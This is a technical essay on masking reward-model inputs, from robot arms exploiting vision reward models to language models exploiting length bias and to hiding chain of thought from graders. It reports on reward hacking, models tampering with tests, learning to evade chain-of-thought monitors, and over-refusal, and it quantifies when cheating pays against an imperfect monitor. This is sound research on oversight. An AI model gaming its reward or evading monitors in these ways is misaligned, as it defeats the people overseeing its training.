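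The closest equivalent of an explicit mask is to segment the image, assigning each pixel to an object, and then paint out the robot or the background. Verghese and Atkeson similarly limited their reward to the motion of points on relevant objects. This assumes a list of relevant objects and a segmentation that is right in every frame, including frames the policy produces while searching for reward. Painting can also leak information, because a grey patch in the shape of the robot arm still reveals the arm's pose. Filling the patch with a guess at what lies behind the arm avoids this but makes the reward depend on that guess.

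### Do policies exploit today's visual reward models?

Recent work often replaces the discriminator with a general-purpose model that scores how well a video of the robot matches a written instruction. The model needs no demonstrations of the new task. It usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so its errors persist, as they do in a frozen preference model.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simple case of exploitation. A policy trained only on a vision-language model's success judgements received increasing predicted reward but never completed the task, because the model often classified failures as successes. As a remedy, the paper uses demonstrations to improve the model's prompt.

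The wording of the instruction can be a spurious feature too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models give unstable scores to the same robot trajectory when someone paraphrases the instruction. This makes the reward less reliable, but the policy can't exploit it because it can't rewrite its instruction, so the problem is more like the lamp than the spinning arm.

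*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already slightly open. The reward model, Robometer, estimates the probability of success from eight frames and the instruction. Further training against Robometer raised the policy's success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the arm failed the task and opened the upper drawer, from 14.1% to 25.0%. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success at least as much and hardly changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures.

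A designer who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Accuracy also looked good before training, when a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were episodes in which little happened, and these were easy to recognise. A random success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training penalises departures from the original one. If the original policy produces an episode $\tau$ with probability $p_0(\tau)$, the new probability is

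$$p(\tau)\propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly if its average reward is higher than the average over everything the policy might do instead. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all episodes was 0.32. Both outcomes should therefore grow at the expense of the remaining failures. With $\beta=1$, and every episode scoring its group's average, success would rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%. Exploitation here doesn't require the reward model to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one.

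On a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block, Robometer's scores depended on a clearly spurious feature, the cube's starting position. When another cube of nearly the same red was present, Robometer scored stacks higher if the cube came from one of the two starting positions, regardless of which cube it was. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase stacks of the wrong cube only in the arrangement where that cube started in the higher-scoring position. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of episodes, and in the other two they tested, wrong stacks disappeared.

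This suggests a short check before training. The designer runs the original policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and compares the reward for wrong-object episodes with the reward for the episodes they could replace. The check was right in all nine of their full training studies, and in seven they made the prediction beforehand. Each check took 120 to 512 episodes, while a single training run took 5,040.

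### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also tested restricting what the reward model sees. After each episode, they took the simulator's record of the scene at each of the eight frames and returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting place. They then rendered the frames again and gave them to the same reward model. If the arm had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer as it was at the start. The policy still acted on its own unedited camera images.

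This is close to an explicit mask for images. The reward model can't reward a drawer's movement if the drawer appears not to have moved, whatever the model has learned about drawers. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed at 0.61. The arm is still visible in the images, which may be why reaching for the wrong drawer still earned some reward.

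The table compares policies trained on the different rewards. All the training took place in simulation, and the last two columns come from 120 trials per row on a real arm:

| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
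| Robometer, other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With the other objects put back, Robometer was about as good a reward as the simulator's own measure. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 13.3 percentage points lower than with unedited images, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 23 points. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, three training runs on the edited images ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

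Two control experiments help to explain the improvement. Re-rendering the final scene without moving anything back didn't fix the problem, so the new rendering wasn't responsible. Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that, instead of hiding the movement of unnamed objects, gave no reward whenever one had moved by more than 1 millimetre. In the drawer task this lowered successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the original policy had nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successes.

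Hiding the other objects also removes any incentive for the policy to leave them alone. Across all episodes, including successful ones, the share in which the upper drawer opened further rose by 4.7 percentage points during training on the edited images. It rose by 5.0 points under the task-completion reward, which also ignores the other drawers. Moving a drawer matters little, but the same edit would hide a glass that the arm had knocked over.

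The method needs a simulator that can restore an earlier scene. With real video, an image editor would have to find the unnamed objects and paint them back where they started, and its mistakes would become part of the reward. Luo and colleagues used the real arm only to test finished policies, so they didn't try this.

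## Does the idea carry over to reward models for language models?

In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues could hide an irrelevant drawer from the reward model because it was a separate object in the scene. The features of a written answer are seldom so easy to separate. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives the time in a sentence, and another gives the same time in three friendly paragraphs. The longer answer's length and tone come from the same words as its content, so a designer can't delete the words that make it long and keep the rest.

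A language model is a policy whose observation is the user's request $x$ and the text so far. Each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. A reward model then gives the finished response $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The reward model is usually a network fitted to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, like the reward networks of Christiano and colleagues.

Text has little that corresponds to the lamp over the robot's table, a spurious feature that the policy can't change. The policy can't change the request either, but a reward term that depends only on the request adds the same amount to every response, so it can't favour one response over another. The spurious features that matter are therefore in the response. The policy writes all of the response, so it can change these features, as it can change the joint speed in Reacher.

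Length is the standard example of a feature that a policy can exploit. Suppose accurate answers in the training data tend to be longer, and the reward network learns to add 1 point for each step up in accuracy and 0.5 points for every extra 100 words (these numbers are invented). A response that is one step less accurate but 400 words longer then scores 1 point more, and the network predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. A policy trained on this reward will learn to pad its answers.

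Explicit masks still work in a few cases. A program can strip headings and bullet points from a response before the reward model receives it, or pass on only the final number of a mathematics answer. It can also withhold the working that a model writes before its answer. For length or tone, the designer usually has to rely on implicit masking, which means training the reward model to ignore a feature it still receives.

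### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (Chen et al., 2024) takes this approach. Its reward network has two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, and their sum predicts which response people prefer. Extra loss terms train $r_L$ to correlate with length and $r_Q$ not to. The designer then discards $r_L$ and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone. In the invented example, the 2 points for 400 extra words would ideally end up in $r_L$ and be discarded with it. The length output is useful during fitting because people's choices may depend on length, and without $r_L$ the network could fit that dependence only through $r_Q$.

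The method has a cost when good answers really do need more words. If true quality has a correlation of $\rho$ with length, then a reward that is uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

with true quality. This is 0.87 for $\rho = 0.5$, which may be acceptable, but only 0.6 for $\rho = 0.8$. Removing the whole correlation therefore hides part of a relevant feature. For requests such as "explain this proof in full", the designer would want the reward to keep some of it.

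*InfoRM* (Miao and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how much information about a response reaches the reward output, much as Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues limited their discriminator. A response's length, like the lamp's brightness, takes very little information to encode, so the limit may not filter it out.

These two methods, like the factored causal reward models, change how the designer trains the reward. A 2026 approach instead starts with a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward.

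### Taking a learned reward apart

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from a language model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning, finds the components of that reward associated with exploitation, and trains the model again without them. The method needs sample responses from both versions of the model, but not the original reward model.

The reconstruction starts from the formula that Luo and colleagues used to predict which mistakes would become more common. Solving it for the reward $R$ gives

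$$\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)} + \log Z(x),$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the earlier model, and $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a request.

Like the logit of a GAIL discriminator, the reward is a log ratio between two policies. It is high for responses that training made more common, whether because they were better or because they were longer. Rewarding both relevant and spurious features was a problem in imitation learning, but it is useful here because Beigi and colleagues want to find both.

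The method has four steps:

1. A new reward network receives five responses to the same request, one from the model after training and four from the model before it, and learns to pick out the trained model's response. If it scores all five equally, it gives the right one a probability of 20%. If it scores the right one 2 points above each of the others, the probability is 65%.
2. A second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, splits the score into parts. Just before the reward network produces its score, it holds a long list of numbers that describe the response. The autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of a few features, chosen from a large set that it has learned. Because the last layer of the reward network is linear, the score becomes approximately a sum, $\hat R = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$, where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $\omega_i$ is how much the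 reward values it.
3. People supply roughly 100 to 500 examples of responses that earned a high reward by exploiting it. The program flags a feature if it adds to the reward on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.
4. The program divides the reward into a clean part and a flagged part, $\hat R = \hat R_{\text{clean}} + \hat R_{\text{flagged}}$, and the language model trains again on a reward that no longer favours the flagged part.

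Step 3 compares each feature with its normal level so that the program doesn't flag features just because they add a lot to the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpfulness feature normally adds 1.0 to the reward with a standard deviation of 0.4, and adds 1.1 on the exploiting examples. That is only a quarter of a standard deviation above normal, so the program doesn't flag it. A feature for repeating the question normally adds 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds 0.5 on the same examples. The program flags this feature because it is three standard deviations above normal, even though it adds less than half as much as helpfulness.

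For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the program flagged 22 features. GPT-4o labelled them from the passages where they were strongest, and the labels fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that had become too cautious, the 19 flagged features concerned refusals, hedging and mentions of safety. The labelled examples given to the method already showed each kind of exploitation, so it found the features involved in a known problem, although Beigi and colleagues write that it found these patterns without their being specified in advance.

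### Results of retraining without the flagged features

The simplest use of the division is to train on $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$ alone. This is closest to a mask, since the flagged features no longer add to the reward. Beigi and colleagues also tried subtracting the flagged part as a penalty, and capping its average at a small fraction of the original level. A fourth version, which needs less compute, generates several responses to each request, picks one with a high clean reward and a low flagged reward, and trains the model to imitate it.

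They compared these with earlier methods in three situations: a model trained too hard on an imperfect reward, a model biased towards length, and a model that refused too often. In the table, "true reward" is the measure they treated as correct in the first experiment. "Longer and worse" is how often a response was both longer and of lower quality than the alternatives.

| Training | True reward | Longer and worse | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
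|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 3.52 | 42% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 32% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| *InfoRM* | 3.95 | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 21% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 16% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Flagged features capped | 4.35 | 15% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Imitating selected responses | 4.12 | 24% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Masking the flagged features, so that they no longer affect the reward, achieves about 80% of the best improvement in true reward. Penalizing them adds a little more, but it also rewards the policy for leaving out caveats, even from medical advice that needs them.

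The refusal columns partly test whether the method hides too much. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. One might have expected the policy to refuse too little, because it loses reward for refusing and the words of a refusal are the same whether or not the request is harmful. The clean part may still have rewarded these refusals, or the penalty for moving far from the previous model may have preserved them.

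The comparison with earlier methods isn't quite fair, because a length penalty doesn't use hundreds of labelled examples of exploitation. The models were also small by current standards. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, although the reconstruction step worked about as well on two other models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues checked that step by rebuilding known reward models, and the rank correlation between the rebuilt and original models was between 0.81 and 0.89.

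The method also lacks the guarantee of an explicit mask, because the network computes the clean features from the whole response and they may still vary with its length. One could test this by lengthening a response without adding content and measuring whether $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$ changes, much as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues swapped the colours of their cubes. Some exploitation also seems to have remained, since the imperfect reward still exceeded the true one by 0.62 after removal of the flagged features and by 0.41 with the penalty, compared with 1.86 after ordinary training.

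### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning from its graders

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning $c$, before the answer $y$. Because the reasoning is separate from the answer, a designer can withhold it from the reward model without deciding which words are relevant. The reward changes from $r(x,c,y)$ to $r(x,y)$, while the language model keeps its reasoning, just as the robot keeps its joint readings.

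OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not receive the model's step-by-step reasoning. (A *grader* is a program, often another language model, whose score feeds into the reward.) The stated purpose is to prevent models from evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a separate system checks the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's concern is therefore that models might evade the monitor, not that the reasoning might mislead the grader.

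This is almost the reverse of the reason for masking a robot's elbow, because the elbow is irrelevant to stacking, while the reasoning may be the best evidence of whether a model cheated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that is easier to monitor because it states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought. If a grader penalized such statements, the model could avoid the penalty by omitting them, whether or not it stopped cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that reasoning may contain information that training discourages in the output, such as an intent to misbehave.

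With the reasoning masked, the policy gains nothing by making it look better. But training still changes the reasoning. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x) + \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,c)\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets makes reasoning more probable when it led to a well-scored answer. The grader's preferences about answers can therefore affect the reasoning indirectly, just as a visible gripper position partly reveals a hidden elbow angle. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites evidence that penalties based on the output alone may also make the reasoning less informative.

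Companies have found it hard to maintain this simple mask, which hides the chain of thought from graders. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders received the chain of thought by mistake during the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on the chain of thought would damage monitorability, and it kept its policy against such grading. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agrees with the analysis.

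Anthropic has had similar lapses. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. It affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. These accidents varied what the graders received during training, but they weren't controlled experiments. The lack of a clear effect at OpenAI may mean that the exposure was too small to matter, or that the tests couldn't detect the change.

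### What a grader may miss

The main objection is that a grader without access to the reasoning will reward some cheating that the reasoning would have revealed, just as the reward network couldn't detect whether the spoon still held food. There is good evidence that seeing the reasoning helps detect cheating. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a more capable model working on programming tasks. GPT-4o detected it much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and outputs.

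Wong and colleagues give figures for a similar task that show when missed cheating becomes serious. Their model earns 3 points for code that passes its tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and it can cheat by interfering with the tests. They calculate that with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The first number fits a cheat that earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. With a detection rate of $d$, cheating would then earn

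$$3.5 - 3d.$$

If honest attempts still earned 1.25, cheating would earn more reward on average whenever the monitor caught fewer than 75% of cases. If withholding the reasoning lowered the detection rate from 90% to 60%, the average reward for cheating would rise from 0.8 to 1.7, and training would start to favour cheating.

OpenAI's guidelines address the objection by using separate systems for grading and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, developers should tune the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment and run a live monitor that can alert a person and pause training. The monitor can use the model's reasoning because its verdict isn't part of the reward. However, if only the monitor detects cheating, the model has already been rewarded for it, and someone has to repair the task or the grader before training continues. Automatically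 discarding the flagged episodes would be quicker, but the reasoning would then affect what training reinforces, which the mask was meant to prevent.

This arrangement is worth the trouble only if the reasoning stays informative, and the evidence on that has become less encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to reduce monitorability much, and that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model with more reasoning could match a larger one with less, and was easier to monitor but cost more to run.

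Pachocki and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that better base models and some architecture changes increased models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over what their reasoning looks like. They call these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. A mask on the grader can remove one cause of this decline, but it has no effect on a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down.

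### Experiments with judges during training

The experiments by Wong and colleagues come closest to varying what a judge receives. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks it could exploit: writing code, answering medical questions and writing short biographies. In the coding task, one version of the training penalised responses that a language model judge flagged based on their text. Another used a *probe*, a small network that receives the model's internal activations instead of the text. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the study doesn't show what happens when a judge loses access to it.

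Neither source of information was enough by itself to prevent reward hacking. Across ten training runs per setting, most runs with the simple judge or the simple probe still ended in it. Performance was slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. The judge and the probe differ in much more than their inputs, so the comparison doesn't show whether text or activations are the better input for an evaluator.

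A control experiment in the same study is more informative about masking. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so that the monitors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 70% and 90% versions matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing reward hacking and at improving performance on the task. The policy learns to trigger a real judge's mistakes because they depend on features of the response, but it can't learn to trigger random mistakes, which don't depend on any feature.

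This supports the central idea behind masking, that the damage comes from errors the policy can influence and not simply from the number of errors. It also agrees with the Reacher result, where an accurate reward network still led to a bad policy.

Heavier or more frequent penalties suppressed reward hacking better, but they also made the policy more likely to learn to get around the monitor. Some more carefully designed versions for the medical and biography tasks reduced reward hacking to its level before training. The improvements came from changes to the monitors, the penalties and the mix of problems, so they aren't evidence that restricting a judge's input helps.

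### How closely text matches the robot experiments

The closest match to *IR3* is Tien and colleagues' work with preference models. Removing the distractors from the Reacher network's input greatly improved the policy, and removing the flagged features from the reward in *IR3* raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.21. Both experiments trained a policy on the restricted reward and evaluated it against a separate standard. But Tien and colleagues knew from the task's formula which inputs were distractors and removed them before fitting the reward, whereas Beigi and colleagues, in *IR3*, had to infer the features from examples of exploitation and removed them after the reward was fitted.

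The evidence that hiding a relevant feature does harm is weaker for language models. *CoT Monitoring* shows that a monitor detects less cheating without the reasoning, but it doesn't show how much more a policy would cheat after training with the restricted grader. A direct test would train the same model twice with the same grader, once letting the grader see the reasoning and once hiding it, and then measure how often the model cheats and how much its reasoning still reveals. Neither the accidental exposures nor the study by Wong and colleagues provides that comparison.

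In another experiment, modeled on the edited images of Luo and colleagues, a program could rewrite every response to a standard length and style before the reward model scores it. The policy would still write freely. This would be closer to an explicit mask than anything in *IR3*, but the program could correct a mistake or drop a necessary caveat, and the reward would then apply to a text that the policy didn't write.

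The results on discriminators carry over least well. A discriminator has to keep learning to drift towards spurious features, but the usual reward model for text stays fixed while the policy trains. The reward network in *IR3* learns to tell two policies apart, but it is trained only once, on responses from two finished models, so it cannot drift either. The block-stacking ablation therefore gives little reason to expect a similar gain from masking a fixed reward model for text.
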